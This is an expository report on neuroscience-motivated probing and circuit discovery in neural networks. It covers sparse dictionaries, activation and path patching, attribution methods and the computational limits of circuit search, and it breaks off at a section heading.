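# Neuroscience-motivated probing for tracing concept circuits in neural networks

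## Concepts, circuits and the tools borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscience-motivated probing applies the methods of brain research to trained neural networks. Researchers give a network chosen inputs, record which of its internal parts respond, and then disturb those parts to test whether the output depends on them. The aim is to produce a concept circuit, which is a map of the parts that represent concepts a person can name, such as "yellow" or "wing", and of the links through which earlier concepts give rise to later ones.

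The subject takes its name from ViSAE, a toolbox for image-recognition networks that Li, Chen and colleagues presented in *Inside the Visual Mind* at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. They worry that a network can label photographs accurately for a bad reason, for instance by calling a bird a waterbird because there is water behind it. A concept circuit ought to expose this. Researchers could in principle find the circuit by disturbing every part of the network in turn, but that takes a lot of computation, so they first use recordings to pick out a short list of candidates.

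### Inside an image classifier

The running example here is a vision transformer, a type of network that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "school bus". A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts the photograph into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. An extra list, the CLS token, doesn't correspond to any patch. It accumulates information about the whole image, and the network computes the label from it at the end.

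These 197 lists pass through twelve layers, or blocks. A block contains an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each list separately. Neither step overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it on:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

The running sum $x$ is the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so a quantity that block 1 writes may still be present at block 11. A link between two concepts can therefore skip several layers.

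A unit is one number in this internal state, either one of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream or the output of one neuron inside an MLP. Its value on a particular image is its activation. Activations change with each image, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. A single image produces about 1.8 million activations in the residual stream alone (197 lists × 768 numbers × 12 layers), too many to read one at a time.

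### Why one unit answers to several concepts

Concepts would be easier to trace if each had its own unit. Neuroscientists half-jokingly call such a cell a "grandmother neuron" because it would fire when a person sees or thinks of her grandmother. A few real cells come close. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what network researchers can take from brain science, cites a human neuron that responds to both pictures of the actress Halle Berry and her written name, as well as artificial cases such as a unit that detects airplanes.

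Most units do not respond to a single concept. Early studies of single artificial neurons followed neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", which treats the individual neuron as the basic working part of the nervous system. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the doctrine transferred badly because single neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads (the separate channels of an attention step) are polysemantic too. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) tested a model for tables of data on hospital emergency records and found that fewer than 1% of its neurons had a statistically significant preference for a specific diagnosis. Their test was strict and some of their samples were small, so the true share may well be higher, but it would have to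 be much higher to support the idea that each unit represents one concept.

The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has units. A toy case shows how that can work. Suppose a layer has only two units and needs three concepts, "yellow", "wheel" and "whiskers". Let each concept be an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart:

- yellow = (0, 1)
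- wheel = (0.87, −0.5)
- whiskers = (−0.87, −0.5)

The second unit's activation is −0.5 for both wheels and whiskers, so a recording of that unit cannot separate them. A later layer can separate them by multiplying the two units' activations by the matching components of each concept's arrow and adding the results (a dot product). For a picture with only a wheel in it, this gives 1 for the wheel arrow and −0.5 for the other two. If yellow and a wheel occur together, their arrows each give 0.5 instead of 1. This interference, which comes from packing three concepts into two units, is tolerable as long as most concepts are absent from most images. A layer with 768 units can hold a very large number of arrows that interfere only slightly.

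Neuroscientists found the same phenomenon in the brain and call it mixed selectivity. He and colleagues point out that brain theorists see it as an asset because it makes a population of cells flexible and expressive, while it is an obstacle for someone trying to interpret a network.

### What a sparse dictionary does

If concepts are directions and not units, the task is to find the directions. A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary model that researchers train for this purpose. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has two matrices. The encoder turns a layer's activation $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, into a much longer list $z$. The decoder then rebuilds the original from $z$:

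$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the long list is anywhere from twice to more than a hundred times the length of $x$. Training minimises one quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

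The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, $S(z)$ penalises having many active entries, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of the decoder is that feature's direction in the layer. In the toy case, a good dictionary would have three entries, one per arrow, and a picture of a wheel would activate only one of them.

In practice, a dictionary's settings are a compromise. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, a follow-up that shares three authors with ViSAE, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a transcoder, a related kind of dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a layer's activations. More features, or more of them active at once, improved the reconstruction but made the features harder to interpret, so they chose an intermediate setting of 6,144 features, eight times the 768 units, with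 about 35 active at once.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to an old dispute among neuroscientists over whether the brain encodes things sparsely, with few active cells, or spreads them over many. The results for vision are encouraging. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites several studies in which sparse features recovered interpretable directions from CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model. But the loss rewards only sparse reconstruction, so whether a given feature corresponds to a human concept has to be tested. Sharkey and colleagues count the weak theoretical basis of these decompositions among the field's open problems.

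### A concept circuit for a school bus

A circuit is a directed graph. Its nodes are named features (or units) that stand for concepts, and its edges show how strongly an earlier concept influences a later one.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that their vision transformer labels "school bus". The concepts in the earliest blocks are colours (yellow, green, white, gray and red). Next come simple patterns and shapes, such as "grid" and "round", followed by recognisable parts of the scene ("sign", "vehicle", "lights" and "trees"). The concepts in the last block are "stop sign", "bus", "flashing lights" and "school", which lead to the label.

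Li and colleagues determine the edges by intervention. To measure the strength of the link from "lights" to "bus", they set the activation of "lights" to zero, let the decoder rebuild the layer without it, and run the next block on the altered layer. They then measure how far the activation of "bus" falls, with a larger fall giving a thicker edge.

Chen and colleagues also give a school-bus circuit, using a different dictionary. It runs from "blue" and "grid" through "wheels" and "windows" to "working vehicle" and "school bus". Like the ViSAE circuit, it goes from colours and textures to parts to the object, though the names mostly differ. Each circuit is a single example that the researchers selected, so the agreement is only suggestive. The ViSAE circuit also includes "trees", which is part of the background. The edge weights are meant to show whether the network uses "trees" to decide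 on the label, since a list of active concepts would be the same either way.

### Two views of the brain

Li and colleagues present ViSAE as a union of two traditions in neuroscience.

The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist of reflexes, explains behaviour by tracing which neurons connect to which and what each does to the signal it receives. A standard example is a monkey judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting. Cells in one visual area respond most strongly to particular directions of motion. They send signals to cells in the parietal lobe, whose firing increases as evidence accumulates. Soon after that firing peaks, the monkey moves its eyes.

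The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, describes thinking through the activity of whole populations of cells, with little reference to how individual cells connect. In this view, the joint activity of many cells is a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and thinking is movement through that space. For the same dot-watching task, researchers plotted activity in the prefrontal cortex against two axes, one for the strength of the motion and one for the monkey's choice, and described the decision as a path through the plane.

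Interpretability methods divide along similar lines. Li and colleagues class activation patching, path patching and causal abstraction as Sherringtonian, and trained classifiers, sparse dictionaries and representation engineering as Hopfieldian. Activation patching replaces one part's activation with its value on another input and measures the change in output. Path patching does the same for a single route between parts, and causal abstraction tests whether a network's internals match a proposed algorithm. Representation engineering finds and edits directions that stand for high-level concepts. *Representation Engineering* (2023) explicitly adopts the Hopfieldian label and sets lower-level mechanisms aside.

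The nodes in a graph of polysemantic neurons have no clear meaning, and a list of each layer's concepts doesn't show how they are connected. ViSAE uses a dictionary to read concepts out of each layer (the top-down half), then traces the influence between them by intervention (the bottom-up half).

The division between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views is less tidy than it looks. Sharkey and colleagues sort the same methods by a different principle. In their scheme, reverse engineering means splitting a network into components and then working out what each one does, while concept-based interpretability means starting from a list of concepts and looking for components that match. They class sparse dictionaries as reverse engineering and trained classifiers as concept-based. Neuroscientists have not settled the matter for brains either, and a 2023 CCN conference session, *Reconciling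 the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, was organised to bring the two camps together. For concept circuits, it is probably best to treat the two views as a description of what a circuit needs, namely connections and meanings, rather than as a theory that the method depends on.

### The neuroscientist's tools on a network

The tools borrowed from neuroscience are more concrete than the borrowed views. He et al. look for a counterpart to each neuroscience method in artificial networks. The table lists the relevant pairings and adds the pairing of stimulation with steering.

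| Tool | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Electrodes or a scanner pick up the activity of some cells or regions | Software saves the activation of every unit as the network processes an image |
| Tuning curve | Vary one property of the stimulus and plot the cell's response | Vary one property, such as hue, and plot the activation of a unit or feature |
| Localizer | Compare two conditions, such as faces and objects, and keep the regions that respond more to one | Run both sets of stimuli and keep the units that respond more to one |
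| Decoder | Predict the stimulus from the pattern of activity | Fit a trained probe to a layer's activations |
| Lesion | Study brain damage, or silence a region for a while with magnetic pulses or light | Ablation: set a unit or feature to zero or to its average |
| Stimulation | Drive cells with current or light | Steering: add, strengthen or remove a concept in the activations |

The methods in the upper four rows measure correlations. A brain region or network unit can be active during a task without helping to perform it. Only the interventions in the lower two rows provide evidence about causation.

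Ablation requires choosing a value to replace the original activation. Zero is a natural choice for a sparse feature, which is off most of the time. But for an ordinary unit whose activation stays around 5, zero may never occur in practice, so any damage could come from the unusual value rather than the loss of information. Many researchers therefore use the unit's average activation instead.

Ablation also needs a comparison. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to region B does the reverse. He and colleagues warn that if only half of that pattern appears, both abilities may depend on one common process. Chen and colleagues showed how much the control matters using Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background tends to match the type of bird. They measured accuracy on waterbirds on land,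 where the two don't match. The unaltered classifier got 48% right, and ablating the background features raised this to 71%. Ablating the same number of strongly active features at random lowered it to 22%, so the gain must come from which features they removed.

Steering can raise a feature's activation as well as lower it. Li and colleagues show a waterbird on land that the network labels "landbird" with 54% confidence. The dictionary gives activations of 2.53 for "tree" and 2.46 for "rock". Raising both to 5.00 increases confidence in "landbird" to 94%, and setting both to zero flips the label to "waterbird", at 89%. Shifting the answer both ways is better evidence than a single ablation would be, although this is one picture and the two features were changed together. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats this kind of edit as the experimental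 step of the scientific method. For example, a researcher sees that a feature for blue plumage is active on a bird, suppresses it, and checks whether the predicted species changes.

Artificial neural networks are easier to experiment on than brains. Brain recordings cover only a sample of cells, lesions have imprecise boundaries, and unobserved factors can distort the results of stimulation experiments. In a network, researchers can record every unit and rerun the same image as often as they like with a single number changed, so any difference in the output is due to that change. They also know the network's wiring and training objective, whereas they have to guess at the objective of a brain region. Activation patching, which copies the activations of chosen units from one run into another, has no close counterpart in animal experiments because nobody can copy the state of a few chosen cells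 from one moment to another.

Complete access to a neural network does not amount to understanding it, though. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection of the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. Similarly, an intervention can set a feature's value exactly without isolating a single concept. Setting the "tree" feature to zero also removes any information about "green" or "outdoors" that the feature carries.

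### Two meanings of "probe"

The word "probe" has two uses in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

In neuroscience-motivated probing, one shows a network chosen stimuli, such as pictures with and without yellow things in them, and records what responds. The activations are the only measurements. The probing suite in *Inside the Visual Mind* provides 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts for this purpose.

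In most of the interpretability literature, a probe is a small classifier, which neuroscientists would call a decoder. To train one, researchers record a layer's activations $x$ on many labelled pictures and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when yellow is present and negative when it is not. High accuracy on new pictures shows that a simple formula can extract information about yellow from the layer, but not that the network uses that information. In this report, "probing" always means the stimulus procedure, and the classifier is called a "trained probe".

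## What it costs to trace a circuit exhaustively

Activation patching is the basic experiment for testing whether one part of a network matters to its output. It uses a clean input that the network handles correctly and an altered input that lacks the information under study but is otherwise as similar as possible. Researchers developed most of these methods on language models, so the first example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Like ViT-B/16, it has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and an MLP. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of image patches, and outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

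A standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought a drink for", which should continue with "Mary". The altered version replaces the second "John" with "Alex", so that nothing in it favours Mary over John. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean sentence and subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". Suppose the difference is 4.
2. Run it on the altered sentence and save every activation. Suppose the difference is now 0.
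3. Run the clean sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with the value saved in step 2.
4. Measure the difference again. If it drops from 4 to 1, the head matters a great deal for choosing Mary. If it stays at 4, swapping this head alone has no effect.

Researchers then restore the head and move on to the next one. The replacement value comes from a real sentence, which avoids the main objection to setting units to zero.

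The altered input determines what the experiment can find. A head that tracks grammar has nearly the same activation on the original and altered sentences, so swapping one activation for the other changes almost nothing, even if the network could not produce a sensible sentence without that head.

The measurement in step 4 can also use probabilities. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied why seven language models make mistakes when they close parentheses in computer code. With $r$ for the correct token and $r'$ for the token that the altered prompt calls for, they scored each head by

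$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r') - P_{\text{clean}}(r')}{P_{\text{clean}}(r')} + \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(r) - P_{\text{patched}}(r)}{P_{\text{patched}}(r)}\right]$$

If a swap lowers the right token's probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the wrong token's from 0.1 to 0.3, the score is ½ × (1 + 2) = 1.5.

Each swap takes one forward pass, a complete run of the network from input to output. Testing $k$ parts on $n$ pairs takes $nk$ passes, plus $2n$ for the first two steps. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so testing all 156 on 100 sentence pairs takes 15,600 patched passes. That takes little computation in such a small model, but the number of passes rises quickly when the parts are smaller. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and testing all 36,864 one by one would take 3.7 million passes. Each pass is also slower in larger models. Rai and colleagues, whose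 largest models had about seven billion weights, searched only among the attention heads and kept every MLP in the circuit because testing the neurons as well would have taken too much computation.

### From parts to edges

Activation patching identifies the parts that matter. A circuit also includes the edges between those parts, which path patching tests. The experimenter picks a sender and a receiver, then swaps the sender's output only where it enters the receiver. Every other part still gets the sender's clean output.

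The residual stream makes this possible. Because it is a running sum, the experimenter can exchange one term in a later part's input and leave the others alone. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the input to a part $v$ as

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right]$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is the contribution of an earlier part $u$ on the clean input, and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is its contribution on the altered input. The switch $i_{uv}$ keeps the edge when it is 1 and cuts it when it is 0, by replacing the clean contribution with the altered one.

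Path patching works backwards from the output. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic version in which the logits are the first receiver and every attention head is a possible sender. Heads whose effect exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations become receivers in the next round, and the program tests the heads before them as senders. This cutoff is stricter for early layers and has no natural value, so they tried four, along with four values of a second threshold for the minimum effect. Larger circuits take more computation because each head that qualifies sets off another round of tests. The whole search also has to run again for each setting of the thresholds.

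ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes a single pass through the edges instead of working in rounds. It starts with every edge in place and tests them one at a time, beginning near the output. For each test, it cuts the edge and measures the change in the output. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays cut for the tests that follow. The result therefore depends on the order of the tests. If two edges carry the same information and either one would suffice, ACDC cuts the one it tests first and keeps the other, because cutting both would change the output too much.

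A network has far more edges than parts. Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion weights, has over 79,000 edges when each attention head counts as four nodes (Sun, 2025, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*). Cutting each edge on 100 input pairs would take 7.9 million passes.

Each search finds a circuit for one task, so a new task needs a new search. Sun divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, scored every edge for each subtask, and found that no two subtasks ranked the edges identically. Exact agreement across 79,000 scores is unlikely, but even at a looser standard (a rank correlation of 0.6) the subtasks fell into about five groups. A circuit traced on sums like 7 + 5 may therefore not show how the same network adds longer numbers.

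### Faithfulness and completeness

After the search, researchers test whether the circuit works by itself. They replace everything outside it with activations from the altered input and compare the result with the full network. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, then faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ comes from the full network, $m(C)$ from the circuit alone, and $m(\varnothing)$ from a run in which every part has its altered activation. In the example above the full network gives 4 and the altered run 0, so a circuit that gives 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. Rai and colleagues use this as their pass mark, although they measure $m$ as the logit of the correct token divided by the largest logit.

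For the John-and-Mary task, Andersen and colleagues found a circuit of 21 heads out of 144 in GPT-2 small that restores 97% of the logit difference. In GPT-2 large, one reduced set of heads reached 107% on a task about dates, presumably because some of the excluded heads had been pushing the output towards the wrong answer.

Some faithful circuits are large. Rai and colleagues counted each attention head at each position in the prompt as a separate candidate. In GPT-2 small, one candidate was enough for a faithfulness of 0.96 when the prompt called for a single closing parenthesis, but reaching 0.90 took 1,264 candidates when it called for three. In CodeLlama-7b, a much larger model trained on code, 5 were enough for the three-parenthesis task. The models' accuracy may explain some of this difference, since CodeLlama solved 98% of those prompts and GPT-2 small solved 49%.

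A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that do the same job. Suppose heads A and B both copy "Mary" to the output, and either would do. A circuit with only A in it is faithful. But removing A destroys the circuit's answer and leaves the full network's answer intact, because B takes over. Wang and colleagues, who traced the John-and-Mary circuit in 2022, used this idea to define completeness. A circuit $C$ is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its parts,

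$$\left|\, m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \,\right| \approx 0$$

Removing the same components from the circuit and from the whole network should have the same effect on both. Checking every subset of components is feasible only for the smallest circuits. A circuit of 21 heads has about 2.1 million subsets, so researchers check a sample. A test that needs less compute is to remove the whole circuit from the network and measure how much of the behavior remains, which should be almost none.

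This kind of redundancy seems to occur in real models. Rai and colleagues amplified four heads in the language model Pythia-6.9b and raised its accuracy on a parenthesis task to around 100%. Amplifying four other heads had the same result. A search that stops at the first adequate set of heads can therefore miss another, although this steering experiment doesn't show that both sets are active in normal use.

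### Estimating every effect from a gradient

Attribution patching replaces thousands of swaps with one estimate. It relies on the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit of change in an activation. For an activation $a$ the estimated effect of the swap is

$$m(a_{\text{altered}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; (a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

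This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent. Two forward passes give the two activations. One backward pass, the operation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every activation in the network at once. For 100 sentence pairs, that makes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, however many parts there are. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is about a fortieth of the compute needed to test 156 parts by patching.

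The edge version, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the sender's contribution by the gradient at the receiver's input:

$$\Delta m_{uv} \approx \left(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

It needs the same three passes per pair, so 79,000 edges cost little more than 156 parts.

The estimate fails where the curve bends. Suppose the output is $m = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and is flat after that. If $a$ is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the altered one, the swap lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Networks have many such flat regions, for instance where an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token.

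Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradients at four evenly spaced points (1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25) are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives the correct value, −1. EAP-IG, the version for edges, moves the network's whole input step by step from one version to the other and averages the gradients at each receiver. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, but Żukowska and colleagues found that three, five and ten steps gave nearly the same results on vision transformers.

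Circuits found with gradient approximations still need to be tested for faithfulness. Rai and colleagues first tried such approximations, including EAP, on the parentheses task, but none gave circuits with reasonable faithfulness. They went back to activation patching and restricted the search to attention heads to keep the computation manageable. They mention the failure as a preliminary finding and publish no scores for the failed circuits, so readers can't tell how far off the estimates were.

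Attribution graphs also use gradients, with sparse features as the nodes. The open-source library circuit-tracer (2025) builds them for language models and needs a trained transcoder for every MLP layer. For a given prompt, it replaces the MLPs with the transcoders and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for that prompt. Each feature's direct influence on later features is then linear, so a gradient measures it exactly. The library runs backward passes from the features it selects and adds error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

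The exactness applies only to this modified network. Each graph describes a single prompt, and it cannot show why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, because their attention patterns are fixed in advance. Researchers still have to intervene on the original network to confirm the important links. Producing a graph takes little compute once the transcoders exist, but training a set of them for a new network takes a lot.

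### Testing fewer candidates

Another way to reduce the computation is to keep the exact tests but run fewer of them. Andersen and colleagues' Accelerated Path Patching removes unpromising attention heads before path patching starts. It uses FLAP, a pruning algorithm for shrinking models, to score each head from its weights and activations without any interventions.

FLAP alone tends to discard the wrong heads, because a head that responds only to one kind of input may look unimportant in general. Andersen and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version, in which the score for each weight is

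$$\tilde{S} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{altered}} \rVert_2$$

A head whose inputs are the same on both sentences scores close to zero, so the contrast acts as a localizer. It has the opposite blind spot, because it misses heads that behave identically in both conditions, and some circuits depend on those heads. The method keeps any head that either version selects.

They compared the method with ordinary path patching on four language models and five tasks. Pruning removed at least 56% of the heads in every case, and the complete procedure took 60% to 93% less time. In the two larger models, it needed 4 to 15 times fewer arithmetic operations. The reduction in computation can exceed the share of heads removed because path patching tests sender-receiver pairs, so halving both the senders and the receivers leaves a quarter of the pairs.

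Acceleration makes the circuits somewhat less accurate. On average, the accelerated circuits restored 70% of the original logit difference, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching, and they contained only about 64% of the heads that path patching found. Once a head is pruned, it cannot return to the circuit because later tests do not include it.

However, missing some of the heads that path patching finds does not always make the circuit worse. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 large, path patching selected 73 heads, which restored 74% of the logit difference. The accelerated method selected 23 of those heads, which restored 80%. Path patching is the reference here only because it is the established method, and some of the heads it finds are evidently unnecessary.

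Pruning based on recorded activations could shortlist candidate heads, but it could not fully replace patching. For the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, path patching found a circuit of 5 heads. To match it, plain FLAP needed 87 heads and the contrastive version needed 38. Those 38 included all 5 heads in the path-patching circuit, plus 33 that patching could rule out.

Żukowska and colleagues reduced the number of edges instead. Their method, Vi-CD, applies ACDC's one-at-a-time edge removal to vision transformers. In the full graph, an edge runs from each head to every head in every later block, so the number of edges grows with the square of both the number of blocks and the number of heads per block. In Vi-CD, all the heads in a block share one input node. For a network with twelve blocks of twelve heads, such as ViT-B/16, this reduces the number of edges from 11,611 to 2,041.

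Żukowska and colleagues altered each photograph by cutting out the object and having another model fill the gap with plausible background, because a photograph has no single word to replace. They used 128 photographs per class. Patching each edge once on each photograph takes about 261,000 passes for a single class. They name the amount of computation as the method's practical limitation.

In return, the circuits are compact. ViT-B still recognised the target class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of its edges, while EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many for comparable accuracy. This accuracy was measured only on images of the target class, so a circuit that gave every image that label would score perfectly. But Żukowska and colleagues report that merging the circuits for two classes gives a working classifier between them, which would not happen if each circuit simply gave every image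 the same label.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on CLIP. Writing a word such as "orange" across a photograph often makes CLIP choose that word as the label. Żukowska and colleagues traced the circuits behind this error and suppressed the influence of the writing along the circuits' edges. For large text, this reduced the error rate from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unmarked photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

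Vi-CD is less suited to explaining why a network calls a bird a waterbird. The background is almost identical in the clean and altered photographs, so edges that carry information about water show little difference and tend to drop out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want circuits for the object itself. Finding a background shortcut would require pairs of photographs in which the bird stays the same and the water changes.

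These circuits also don't show which concepts are involved, because their nodes are whole heads and MLPs, each of which may handle many concepts at once. Splitting the nodes into features brings back the problem of scale. With 6,144 features per layer, the dictionary size Chen and colleagues chose, two neighbouring layers have about 38 million possible links between them.

### Limits on any search

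Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many versions of the problem an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist. One version is to find a set of at most $u$ neurons that reproduces a multilayer perceptron's output on a given input when all other neurons are removed. Trying every combination is impractical, since even 156 parts have about 10⁴⁷ subsets. They showed that this version is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

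Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network has few layers, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximately smallest one. Finding a small set of neurons to patch is hard in the same way. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, not only the ones tested, the problem falls in a class thought to be harder still. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs.

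These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have regular structure that makes their circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They prove the results for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and extend them to transformers only insofar as a transformer contains MLPs and the search is among neurons.

The problem becomes tractable if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest possible. A quasi-minimal circuit works and contains at least one part whose removal would break it, but it may also contain any number of useless parts. Adolfi and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for finding quasi-minimal circuits. They argue that ACDC is well suited to finding them too, which would explain the surplus parts in its circuits and why its results vary between tasks.

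Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what stronger guarantees cost. Ordinary faithfulness tests sample some inputs, and a small change to one of them can make the circuit and the network disagree. Hadad and colleagues instead require agreement at every point in a region around each test image:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

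where $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. No number of forward passes can establish this, because the region contains infinitely many images. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$.

Each step of the search now requires a proof instead of a forward pass, and the number of steps depends on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with $|G|$ parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log |G|$ checks, or around 8 for 156 parts. Ensuring that removing any single part would break the circuit takes on the order of $|G|^2$ checks, or about 12,000 in the worst case for 156 parts.

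Even if removing any single component breaks a circuit, a smaller circuit may still exist. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, which the network combines by exclusive or. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component gives a wrong answer, but removing both copies of $x_1$ gives the right one. They ran their experiments on vision models that are standard in verification research. Their guarantee holds only within the regions they specify.

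Adolfi and colleagues found that one of the problems they analysed is easy. The task is to find neurons whose activation is above a threshold on every input from one set and below it on every input from another, such as pictures with and without a wheel. They call these gnostic neurons, another name for the grandmother neurons of brain research. Finding them takes one forward pass per picture and then a comparison of the activations with the threshold, and the amount of computation hardly depends on how many neurons there are. The problem stays tractable if each neuron must also affect the output when someone intervenes on it, because the neurons can be tested one at a time. The result is a set of neurons with no edges between them, and the set may well be empty because most neurons respond to several concepts.

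## Choosing stimuli and measuring what each unit responds to

Recording a network's units takes little computation, but what the recordings can reveal depends on the pictures. Suppose two units in an image classifier have these activations:

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow school bus | 4 | 4 |
| Grey car | 0 | 0 |
| Lemon | 4 | 0 |
| White school bus | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who shows only the yellow bus and the grey car can't tell units A and B apart, and might label both of them "yellow" or both "bus". Showing more yellow buses and grey cars wouldn't help. Adding the lemon and the white bus shows that unit A responds to yellow and unit B to buses. A third unit that responds only to whiskers would stay at zero for all four pictures and look the same as a unit that does nothing.

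*From Activation to Causality* (2026) warns of the same problem in brain research, where a region may respond strongly to pictures of a concept because of a visual or semantic cue that tends to accompany it. The proposed remedy, BrainCause, combines generative models with models of the brain to synthesise controlled stimuli.

### ViSAE's pictures and vocabulary

ViSAE relies on breadth. Its vocabulary of 16,000 concepts is "visually grounded", so it consists of words for things that can be seen in a picture. Li and colleagues sort these words into four levels and match each level to a part of the brain:

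| Level | Examples | Brain area |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | "red", "lime", "edges", "dots" | Primary visual cortex |
| Intermediate | "wooden", "striped", "triangle" | Secondary visual cortex |
| Object | "dog", "airplane", "wings" | Temporal lobe |
| Scene | "playing basketball", "leap", "above" | Parietal lobe |

The levels are a useful checklist. Collecting concepts from the labels of object photographs would yield plenty like "dog" and "airplane" but could easily miss "above" or "leap". Matching the levels to brain areas organises the vocabulary, but it is no evidence that the network resembles a brain, because sorting the words differently would leave every activation unchanged.

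Testing for a resemblance requires brain data. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared the activations of sparse features with fMRI scans of people viewing the same photographs. The highest cosine similarity was 0.76, where 1 would mean the two patterns were proportional. This is the best match out of many, so it is weak evidence of how closely a typical feature follows the brain.

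ViSAE also trains its sparse dictionary on the 64,000 images in its suite, so concepts that always appear together can merge into one feature during training. Suppose "yellow" and "bus" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are always present together, each at strength 1. If the sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations, two separate features incur a penalty of 2, while a single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours one "yellow bus" feature, and no later analysis of that feature can separate the two concepts.

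The suite has only four times as many images as concepts. Most images show several concepts, so the average concept appears in more than four, but common ones such as "red" must account for a large share of those appearances. Some rare concepts may appear in only a handful of images, which would make them hard to distinguish from whatever else those images show.

### What the 20-fold gain in coverage measures

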